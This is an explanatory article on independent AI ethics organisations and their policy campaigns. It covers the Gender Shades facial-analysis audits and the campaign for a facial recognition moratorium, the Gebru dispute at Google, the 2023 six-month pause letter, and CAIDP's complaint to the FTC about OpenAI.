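# Independent AI ethics organisations in policy debates: pausing AI or governing it step by step

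## What these organisations are, and what a pause can mean

Independent AI ethics organisations are research, audit and advocacy groups that work outside the companies that build AI. They study how AI systems affect people, for instance in hiring, policing or health care, and press legislators, regulators and companies to act on their findings. Most of the well-known ones date from 2016 or later. They are part of civil society, the non-profit bodies outside government and business. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) includes associations, advocacy groups, research organisations, unions and community groups in that category.

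Unlike older rights groups, many of these organisations are practitioner-led, meaning their leaders have built, deployed, tested or audited AI systems. When such an organisation tells a committee that a product fails on some faces, it has often run the test itself. It may call for a moratorium, or pause, which is a temporary halt to some activity. It may also call for practical governance, meaning specific, enforceable measures that stop short of a general halt.

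### The main kinds

Research institutes publish studies and policy proposals. The AI Now Institute in the United States was founded in 2017 and became independent in mid-2022. Its leaders advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, in 2021. In Britain, the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 with partners including the Royal Society and the industry body techUK. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021. TIME reported that part of its work concerns the poorly paid workers AI companies depend on.

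The Algorithmic Justice League is an advocacy group that grew out of technical tests. Its founder, Joy Buolamwini, was a graduate student at MIT when face analysis software failed to detect her face, so she finished her project wearing a white mask. She launched the League in 2016. She then wrote *Gender Shades* with Gebru, which found large gaps in accuracy by gender and skin type in commercial products from companies including IBM and Microsoft.

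The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) assesses national AI policies, advises governments and trains people for policy work. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, it began in July 2020 under Marc Rotenberg, a long-standing privacy advocate, as a project of another think tank.

Other organisations are networks of practitioners. Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in 2018 to teach the public about AI ethics and bring citizens into government consultations. ForHumanity uses volunteers to write audit rules. Its founder, Ryan Carrier, spent 25 years in finance and ran a hedge fund that used AI algorithms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. According to ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, the project started in 2016 and anyone who joins can comment on the rules word by word.

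Humane Intelligence organises public tests of AI systems, including "bias bounties", which reward outsiders for finding a system's biases. Its co-founder Rumman Chowdhury had earlier founded an audit company and then directed an ethics team at Twitter, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Rumman Chowdhury*. Humane Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones* dates the group to 2022, when it was called Bias Buccaneers. In 2025 Chowdhury stepped down as head of the non-profit and formed a public benefit corporation, a business with a social purpose in its charter, also called Humane Intelligence.

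The label "practitioner-led" fits some of these groups better than others. It describes DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and Humane Intelligence well. CAIDP is much more a body of policy specialists, and AI Now has both policy staff and technical staff, such as its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf. Newer groups are even harder to classify. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Miles Brundage had founded a non-profit called AVERI to press for independent safety audits of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, is a practitioner, but ethics groups have often left his subject to others.

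### The 2020 dispute at Google

AI companies have employed ethics researchers too. Such a team can inspect code and data that outsiders never see, but the employer can decide what the team publishes. Gebru ran into this limit in late 2020, when she co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. It later appeared as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Fortune (2020) reported that both sides agree her departure followed Google's request to withdraw the paper. They disagree about whether the request was reasonable and whether she resigned.

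Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, put the company's case in an email to staff, published in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that reviewers received the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that the authors submitted it without waiting for comments. He said the reviewers found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". By his account, it discussed the environmental impact of large models but left out later research on efficiency, and it raised the issue of bias but left out recent work on reducing it. Gebru replied with conditions for staying, including that Google identify everyone Dean and a fellow manager had consulted. If Google refused, she would leave and agree an end date. Dean said that Google accepted her decision to resign.

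In a message to an internal staff list, which Platformer also printed, Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before the writing began, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. By her account, a senior manager then called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract it by 27 November. Her own manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written them. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported her statement on Twitter that she had asked to negotiate. In a later interview with the magazine, she said that she had answered the objections in six pages and was asked in reply only to confirm that she had retracted the paper or taken the names off it. She maintains that Google fired her.

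It is unclear from the emails which word is right. This matters less for the question of independence than it seems, because in both accounts Google's managers decided whether a critical paper about a technology central to Google's business could appear under its employees' names. They had that power even if all of Dean's criticisms were fair.

In the MIT Technology Review interview, Gebru called for more independent research, outside oversight of technology companies and legal protection for whistleblowers, without rejecting ethics research inside companies. She feared that without such protection, in-house researchers would serve as what her co-lead called a "fig leaf". She opened DAIR a year to the day after her exit. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021) gives freedom from "Big Tech's pervasive influence" as the institute's purpose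 and names four philanthropic funders. She told *Wired*, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021), that she wanted to show that a research body could run on other incentives "instead of fighting from the inside". She still held this view in an interview with Satyanarayana, *Timnit Gebru* (2026), where she said that the incentives of American science had to be separated from corporations and the military, and that its money had to come from other sources.

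### Mixed bodies and groups concerned with extinction

Some organisations bring companies and their critics together. The best known is the Partnership on AI. According to its own timeline, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft created it in 2016. Its *Transparency and Governance* describes a broader founding coalition that also included civil society and universities, though the first grants came from those five companies and Apple. Both foundations and companies now fund it. In *Global Consensus on AI is Fragmented. PAI has a Plan*, its staff describe their role as that of an "honest broker".

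The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year as a member, complaining of an "increasingly smaller role for civil society". VentureBeat reported that Access Now had not seen the Partnership change how member companies behaved, and was frustrated that the Partnership would not back a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance. Other groups have judged membership worthwhile, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Montreal institute, which are both partners. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and each group defines it differently. AI Now refuses corporate donations and the Montreal institute invites corporate sponsors, while Ada Lovelace Institute's *Our funders* stresses independence from government and universities as well as from business.

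Separate groups work on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. One is the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the common shorthand of an "AI-Ethics community" concerned mainly with immediate impacts and an "AI-Safety community" concerned with existential threats.

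*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a standing complaint that each side has about the other. The "distraction argument" is that attention to improbable catastrophes draws money and talent away from work on the discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour that already fall hardest on marginalised people. The "scoping argument" is that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

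The two research communities mostly keep apart. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. However, 51% of authors with two or more papers had used both fields' vocabularies in their publications. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers on how much each engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Disengagement is not necessarily hostility, since a paper on credit scoring has no particular reason to discuss extinction. Only 32 papers attacked the other side outright, while 59 tried to join the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that both fields worry about transparency and weak governance.

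Campaigners move between AI ethics and AI safety more easily than these figures suggest. CAIDP's board includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about losing control of AI. Khlaaf, at the AI Now Institute, by contrast, separates real safety problems from what the institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims".

### Channels to policymakers

Whatever their quarrels, these groups reach governments by much the same routes:

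- Testimony is evidence given to a legislature in person, as when an AI Now director appeared before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, an event the AI Now Institute lists beside city council hearings.
- Consultation responses are written comments that an agency has invited, such as those Carrier sent for ForHumanity to NIST, the US standards agency, on its AI risk framework.
- Complaints ask a regulator to use powers it already has; CAIDP took one about OpenAI to the FTC in 2023.
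- Coalition letters pool many signatures behind one demand, as in the European Digital Rights call for red lines in the EU's AI law, which the Montreal institute supported.
- Standards committees write the technical specifications that companies follow and that laws sometimes rely on.
- Technical tests, of the kind the Algorithmic Justice League ran on face analysis products, produce evidence that a company has to answer.
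- The press carries findings to voters, and to officials who will never open the report.

### Four things called a moratorium

A moratorium lasts for a fixed period or until stated conditions are met. In AI policy, the word has referred to at least four proposals, which differ in who has to stop and what they have to stop doing.

| Moratorium on | Who has to stop | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
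| A use, such as facial recognition by police | The agencies or firms using the system | Research, and all other uses |
| Training frontier models | The few companies able to train them | Use of the models already released |
| Building data centres | Developers, and the authorities that grant permits | Computing in existing centres |
| State AI laws | State legislatures and law enforcers | Development and use of AI |

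A halt to police facial recognition, training runs or construction restrains people who build or use AI, while a halt to state laws restrains the officials who would regulate them. The second kind is a form of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. An organisation that wants more public control over AI companies can therefore support the first kind and oppose the second without contradicting itself. AI Now has done roughly that. Its co-executive director, Amba Kak, testified in May 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI enforcement. According to the institute's announcement, it hosted the launch of a report on using policy to stop data centre expansion that December. InfluenceWatch describes CAIDP as supporting slower AI development, and in May 2025 CAIDP urged state attorneys general to oppose pre-emption.

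A training pause divides the field more deeply. It would not affect hiring software and face recognition already in use, so a group concerned with present harms gains little from it directly. The usual case for such a pause also rests on a forecast about future systems that some of these groups reject; Gebru and her co-authors responded to the 2023 letter with their own statement. Someone who fears extinction has the opposite priorities, since a ban on police face recognition does not slow the development of the most capable models. The two sides can more easily find common ground on data centres, which use local electricity and water and also supply the computing power that frontier training needs.

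A pause can also be a form of governance. A city that suspends police facial recognition for two years has adopted a specific rule that a court can enforce.

### The practical measures

In an algorithmic audit, either the maker or an outsider tests a system against stated criteria. Under ForHumanity's version, the auditor must either certify compliance or report non-compliance. An impact assessment requires an organisation to work out whom a system could harm before putting it to use. Disclosure rules require companies to reveal how a system works and how they tested it. The Algorithmic Justice League, for example, wants to know where the input data came from and how the maker measured performance. Monitoring continues after release, often with a duty to report serious failures.

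Other measures deal with consequences. Liability makes a developer or user pay for the damage a system does, and redress lets the person harmed contest a decision or have it put right. Whistleblower protection shields employees who report what their company would prefer to keep quiet. Limits on particular uses allow a technology in general but restrict it in named settings, such as policing or hiring. A red line is the strictest measure and bans a use or a capability whatever safeguards the developer offers.

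## The campaign for a moratorium on facial recognition

In 2019, four years before the argument over pausing frontier AI, ethics organisations were asking governments to halt the use of facial recognition. This technology compares a face with stored photographs, either to confirm someone's identity or to pick a stranger out of thousands or millions of pictures. A related technology, facial analysis, estimates traits such as age, gender or mood without identifying the person. The campaign mainly opposed police use of facial recognition, but its best-known evidence came from a test of facial analysis, and the companies emphasised this difference.

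### The Gender Shades audit

The photographs that researchers used to test facial analysis software mostly showed light-skinned people. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) put the share at 79.6% in a US government benchmark and 86.2% in a second benchmark. They therefore built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the skin colours of people in the African and Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the range.

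A dermatologist decided each face's skin type on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They labelled everyone male or female because the products gave only those two answers. This gave them four groups to compare.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. The table shows the share of each group that each product mislabelled.

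| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Across all the faces, the products were right between 87.9% and 93.7% of the time. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors.

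Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether poor photographs explained the gap, because the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. They looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and skin types varied widely. The pattern held, and Microsoft's product made mistakes only on darker-skinned women in that group. They left open whether skin colour itself caused the gap or was correlated with facial features that were rare in the training data.

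### The follow-up audit and Amazon's reply

Buolamwini and Gebru had sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and made the names public the following February. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 to see what naming the companies had achieved. All three had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about six months. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM.

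The audit very probably caused some of this improvement, since IBM and Microsoft both cited *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. It is less certain how much the products improved in general, because the companies could have tuned them to do well on this kind of portrait.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's Rekognition mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, mislabelled 22.5%. Neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. There were no 2017 figures for either company, so the comparison cannot prove that firms improve only when someone names them. It did draw attention to Amazon, which was promoting Rekognition to police forces.

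Amazon rejected the findings in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Matt Wood, an executive at its cloud business, AWS, objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which police do not use to identify suspects, and had used an outdated version. He also complained that they had not disclosed their confidence threshold, the score below which a user discards the software's answer. Amazon told police to use 99% and to treat a match as only one part of an investigation. In its own test on more than 12,000 images, AWS found no significant difference in gender classification across six ethnic groups. It also compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and got no false matches at 99%.

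The point about analysis and recognition had outside support from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, whose *Note to Press* (2019) accused the coverage of confusing the two technologies. This is a fair criticism of anyone who read the audit as a measure of false arrests, because a product that mistakes a woman for a man will not necessarily mistake her for a wanted criminal.

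Other tests had measured matching directly, however. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of all 535 members of Congress against 25,000 police mugshots, and Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of them. According to BGR's *Amazon's Response To Its Mugshot AI Labeling Congressmen As Criminals* (2018), Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at 80%. But that was the default setting, and no US law required police departments to change it.

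In December 2019, NIST published tests of 189 algorithms. In one-to-one matching, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm, and African American women often had the highest rates. These results made it hard to argue that the disparity was limited to gender classification, although individual products could perform much better or worse.

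In April 2019, 26 researchers defended the auditors by publishing a rebuttal of Amazon and asking it to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. The signatories included a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business and Yoshua Bengio, who had recently won the Turing Award. Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* that employees of Google, Facebook and Microsoft also signed.

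### From a company pledge to Congress

The Algorithmic Justice League first tried persuasion through the *Safe Face Pledge*, a joint project with a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school that opened for signature in December 2018. Companies that signed promised to show that they valued human life and rights, address bias, be transparent and write these commitments into their business practices. Under the last promise, their sales contracts with police had to require any force that broke the terms to stop using the product.

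Three companies, Robbie.AI, Yoti and Simprints, signed the Safe Face Pledge at the start, according to Biometric Update's *Algorithmic Justice League calls on facial recognition companies to pledge ethics*. So did the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the later pause letter, according to *FLI Signs Safe Face Pledge* (Conn, 2018). The big vendors did not sign, and the organisers closed the project in February 2021.

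Ryan Calo, a law professor on AI Now's board whose work Microsoft also helped to fund, argued early on in Stanford CIS's *Privacy groups urge tech firms to sign Safe Face Pledge* that if some companies refused to sell facial recognition, others would step in. He also argued that the public should be able to control its own government agencies.

In May 2019 Buolamwini told the House oversight committee that she had approached many prominent vendors directly and that they had declined to sign. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), she gave their refusal as part of her reason for requesting a moratorium on police use of facial recognition and other facial analysis. The moratorium would last "unless and until" lawmakers, working with the communities affected, adopted rules for responsible use.

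The rest of her list was practical governance. She wanted companies to obtain consent before analysing customers' faces, vendors to report bias and accept independent tests, and the law to protect researchers who investigate commercial systems. She proposed the halt to allow time for these rules to be put in place. Her evidence on policing came mostly from outside the United States, because American police forces did not publish error figures. In South Wales, for example, 91% of the police system's identifications had been false.

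Both parties were receptive to a moratorium, according to VentureBeat's *Facial recognition moratorium receives bipartisan support in Congress*. One concern was the technology's use at protests. Another witness recalled that Baltimore police had used it on demonstrators in 2015, after Freddie Gray's death in police custody. Twelve days after the hearing, the League joined more than 60 groups in asking the committee for a federal moratorium covering police and immigration enforcement. The ACLU and the NAACP signed, as did the free-market groups FreedomWorks and TechFreedom and several orders of Catholic nuns. That October, in *Buolamwini Testimony in Support of S.1385 and H. 1538*, Buolamwini (2019) supported a similar halt on government use in Massachusetts.

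AI Now, co-founded by Meredith Whittaker, asked for more. Whittaker had worked at Google for thirteen years and helped to organise its staff against projects they considered unethical. In January 2020, *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (Whittaker, 2020) called for a halt to facial recognition in all "sensitive social and political" settings, whether police, employers or landlords were using it. She doubted that technical standards alone would be enough, because a vendor could pass a narrow test and then advertise its product as safe for any purpose.

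### Why a halt looked workable

Facial recognition suited a moratorium unusually well. It was sold as an identifiable product, so a law could specify what an agency must not buy. The buyers were also known, and many were police departments that answered to a city council, which could act without waiting for Congress or other cities. Council members could also cite a number that measured the harm, or something close to it.

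Buolamwini warned Congress against a law that covered only facial recognition. She noted that IBM had used New York police footage to develop a tool for searching video by skin tone and hair colour, which could support racial profiling without identifying anyone.

San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, eight days before Buolamwini testified. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that summer. The ACLU, which was already campaigning to give communities control over police surveillance equipment, did much of the local organising. The ethics researchers supplied evidence to a movement that rights groups had built.

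### The company halts of June 2020

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests against racism in policing spread across the country. Within three weeks, the three largest American companies in the dispute had changed their policies on facial recognition. IBM left the general facial recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until Congress had regulated it.

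The protests explain the timing of the companies' decisions. Amazon had known about the audit since January 2019 and kept selling facial recognition to police for more than sixteen months. IBM and Microsoft had responded to *Gender Shades* by improving their products, which they kept on the market.

The research better explains what the companies chose to give up. Of the many products they sold to police departments, they withdrew the one for which there was published evidence of racial disparity and a detailed proposal for a halt. Microsoft's condition, a federal law, was close to what the League had proposed to Congress a year earlier. This explanation is an inference from dates and wording, and commercial motives may also have mattered. Some cities acted in 2019 without a national wave of protest, but no large vendor did. It seems reasonable to credit the campaign with the early city bans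 and the protests with most of the pressure on companies, which then borrowed the campaign's terms.

### The objection from accuracy

Police and vendors had a serious case against a halt, which would end the technology's benefits along with its harms. ITIF's *Statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform Regarding Facial Recognition* (2019) accepted that Congress should do more to make government use fair and reliable, but called bans and moratoriums misguided because they would make police less effective. According to the U.S. House of Representatives record, a Democrat and a Republican jointly submitted the think tank's letter. Amazon said the technology had helped to find trafficked and missing children, and that it had received no reports of misuse by police in over two years of sales.

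Vendors could also say that the fault was temporary. The follow-up audit helped them, because Microsoft had nearly closed its error gap in little more than a year, which weakened the argument that its product was unfit for use. If error is the reason for a moratorium, the moratorium should end once the errors are small and evenly spread.

Whittaker replied that greater accuracy does not change who uses the system on whom. Employers, landlords and police use it on people with less power, and a more accurate system lets them do so more effectively. She quoted the privacy scholar Woodrow Hartzog, who called facial recognition "incredibly harmful when it's inaccurate and incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets". Buolamwini likewise told Congress that governments could abuse these tools however well they worked.

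The auditors themselves warned that a well-meant audit can harm the people it aims to protect (Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and colleagues, 2020). For example, IBM tried to reduce bias by collecting a more varied set of faces from Flickr, whose users had never agreed to help train facial recognition.

The two arguments therefore lead to different policies. If the problem is error, police may use the technology once testing shows that it meets a set threshold. Even a perfect system would need legal limits, such as a warrant requirement, if the problem is surveillance, and some uses would need a permanent ban. The campaign made both arguments at once, which brought it a broad coalition but left unclear what would justify lifting the moratorium.

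Virginia shows the risk of basing the case for a moratorium on bias. In 2021 the state barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature approved. In 2022 it accepted the argument about bias but turned it into a condition for resuming use, allowing products that scored at least 98% in NIST's tests with little variation between demographic groups.

### Where things stand in 2026

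New Orleans also loosened its ban in 2022, less than two years after adopting it, to allow searches in violent crime cases. San Francisco kept its ban, but the Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's officers had asked other police forces, which a local ban does not cover, to run searches for them.

Not all the company halts have lasted. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021. Congress has not passed the law that Microsoft set as its condition. IBM, which had publicly left the market, took a contract in 2023 to supply the British government with a biometric system that includes face matching for police and immigration officials. Other vendors kept selling to American police throughout, much as Calo had predicted.

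Government use of facial recognition has grown in the places that most worried campaigners in 2019. In 2025, US immigration agents began using a phone app to identify people on the street. That August, the British government announced ten more vans with live facial recognition cameras. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, restricts live identification by police in public places.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) scans travellers' faces at American airport checkpoints. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) spent two years collecting accounts of these scans from hundreds of passengers. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), 99% said nobody had told them aloud that they could opt out. The passengers chose to report their experiences, so the figure may not hold for passengers in general.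 The League asked the TSA to halt the programme.

A bill for a federal moratorium was first introduced in Congress in 2020. Mills (2026) reported in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* that five Democratic legislators reintroduced it on 25 September 2026. It would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make some grants conditional on states passing matching bans, an idea close to the coalition's 2019 request. Mills also reported that the ACLU had filed two lawsuits that year, in Maryland and Florida, over arrests that followed false matches.

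Local councils are still more active, with mixed results. In September 2026, a Maui County committee voted 7 to 1 for safeguards on licence plate readers but postponed a bill on facial recognition, which the island's police do not yet use, according to Maui Now's *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill* (2026).

In New York City, the campaign now targets businesses. Sponsors of a bill to stop shops and venues from scanning customers' faces said that by August 2026 it had the backing of the mayor's administration and a majority of the council (Lane, 2026, *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*). They announced the bill outside Madison Square Garden, whose owner has used the technology to turn away lawyers involved in lawsuits against the venue.

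## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

On 28 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking private companies to stop building products that did not exist yet, whereas the facial recognition campaign had asked public agencies to stop using an existing one. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, four months before the letter and GPT-4, then its most capable language model, two weeks before it.

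### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Training is the long computation that produces a model. The pause was to include all the key developers and be open to outside checks. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

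Most AI research could continue during the pause, and companies could keep selling their existing models. The laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, but the letter's footnote to the phrase cited the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Those principles require only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". Developers could not tell from the letter which of these very different standards they had to meet.

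The letter also asked developers to work with policymakers on a list of governance measures:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools to identify synthetic media and trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to deal with the economic and political disruption that AI would cause.

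Ethics organisations already supported several of the letter's proposals, particularly audits and liability. They were less likely to accept the threshold for the pause. Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) states that the computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply to training runs above a set amount. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could not have enforced a limit at that level until it did.

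The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. More than 1,000 people had signed by the time it appeared, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later reached 31,810. Some early signatures were fake, which the institute blamed on people who shared the letter before its planned release.

### The reply from the Stochastic Parrots authors

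The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper at the centre of Gebru's dispute with Google, as evidence that AI poses profound risks. The paper's authors did not welcome the citation, and DAIR published their response, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), on 31 March.

They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarking, which they said they had proposed in their own paper, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. They did not want to leave the decisions to academics either, because many depend on Silicon Valley for money. They said the people most affected should have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, and artists whose work companies had used without permission.

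Gebru and colleagues objected mainly to the letter's framing. They argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the software can do and make it seem responsible for its own effects, when the companies that build it are responsible. They traced this language to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores the damage AI is already doing. They also rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to whatever the companies produce. In their view, the race to build larger models was a series of business decisions that regulation could change, and arguing over its speed meant accepting the race itself.

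The statement says that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which it lists as the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. This is an overstatement, because the letter did warn about propaganda and lost jobs, and the liability and watermarking it called for would apply to products already on sale. But it did not mention the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies or the people whose writing and pictures had gone into the training data, and a pause in training larger models would not have helped either group.

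Gebru and her co-authors wanted regulation that enforced transparency. Companies would have to make clear when media was synthetic, and document and disclose their training data and model designs. Builders would be accountable for their products' outputs, and regulators would act against exploitative labour practices. None of this requires a halt, but the statement does not argue that a pause would do damage, and ethics researchers had themselves asked for a moratorium on police facial recognition four years earlier. They disagreed with the letter about what the danger was, and therefore about what should be stopped.

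Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher cited in the letter, belonged to neither camp. She had argued that existing AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war and climate change, and told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to do so. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied to complaints about the citations that citing researchers implied their support only for the sentence that cited them, not for the whole letter.

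### Other responses

AI Now took much the same position as DAIR. Sarah Myers West, then its managing director, said that the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" by focusing on hypothetical, long-term risks. AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* lists her own concerns, including the likely dominance of Google and Microsoft, the jobs of creative workers and companies' inflated claims about their products.

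Some people in AI governance thought the letter asked for too little. In *Large language models don't need a pause on research*, Sutcliffe (2023) called for an immediate product recall, which would have taken chatbots already in use off the market.

Others supported the pause. In Montreal, the research consortium IVADO, which is separate from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, endorsed it in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and said that several of its leaders had signed. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, Bengio explained that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, but that progress had accelerated unexpectedly. The philosopher Seth Lazar also signed, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*. In the comments there, however, another philosopher, Andrew Sepielli, worried that only the more conscientious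 developers would stop, giving the rest time to get ahead.

Industry allies rejected the letter's premise. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank friendly to large technology companies, wrote that "the sky is not falling" (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*).

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

CAIDP also wanted a pause, though a different one, and had planned its campaign before the letter appeared. On 20 March, CAIDP (2023) announced that it would ask the FTC to "hit the pause button" on commercial releases of GPT, citing bias, secrecy and the risk that people might lose control of the technology. CAIDP's president, Marc Rotenberg, also signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, NBC New York reported. For CAIDP at least, concern about present harms and fear of losing control led to the same policy.

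CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), filed on 30 March, relied on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
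3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

Much of CAIDP's evidence came from OpenAI, which had published a document with GPT-4 describing the model's risks, including its tendency to reproduce demeaning stereotypes about marginalised groups. CAIDP argued that OpenAI had therefore sold the model knowing of the danger, and that disclaimers and usage rules did not excuse it. In its complaint, CAIDP also quoted the *Stochastic Parrots* paper on the harm that undocumented training data can do, and judged GPT-4 against the FTC's guidance that AI should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound".

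CAIDP added that GPT-4 violated the OECD principles, which the United States had endorsed, and the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 text supported by more than 70 organisations. The Act lets the commission treat "established public policies" as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main basis for its decision. To prove unfairness, CAIDP still had to show actual or likely injury, and the manufacturer's list of risks was only partial evidence of that.

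CAIDP asked the FTC to halt further commercial deployment of GPT, require independent assessment before any future release and throughout the product's life, and set up a public system for reporting incidents. It also asked the agency to write baseline rules for all generative AI products. The two proposed pauses differed in several ways:

| | Future of Life Institute letter | CAIDP complaint |
|---|---|---|
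| What stops | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Further commercial deployment of GPT |
| Who stops | All AI laboratories | OpenAI |
| For how long | At least six months | Until safeguards are in place |
| Who could enforce it | Governments, if the laboratories refused | The FTC, under existing law |

CAIDP's version resembled the Algorithmic Justice League's 2019 proposal to Congress, which also made the end of the halt depend on new safeguards. CAIDP's version needed no new law or agreement among rival companies, but it would have let OpenAI train a larger model in private, which the letter was meant to prevent.

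On the day of the complaint, the European consumer organisation BEUC called on EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT. Its deputy head, Ursula Pachl, told Meyer that waiting years for the EU's AI Act was "not good enough". A Berlin technology lawyer saw "no chance" that EU-level regulators would act while legislators were still negotiating the Act. National authorities had more freedom, and the next day Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. This was the only enforced halt that spring. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and age checks.

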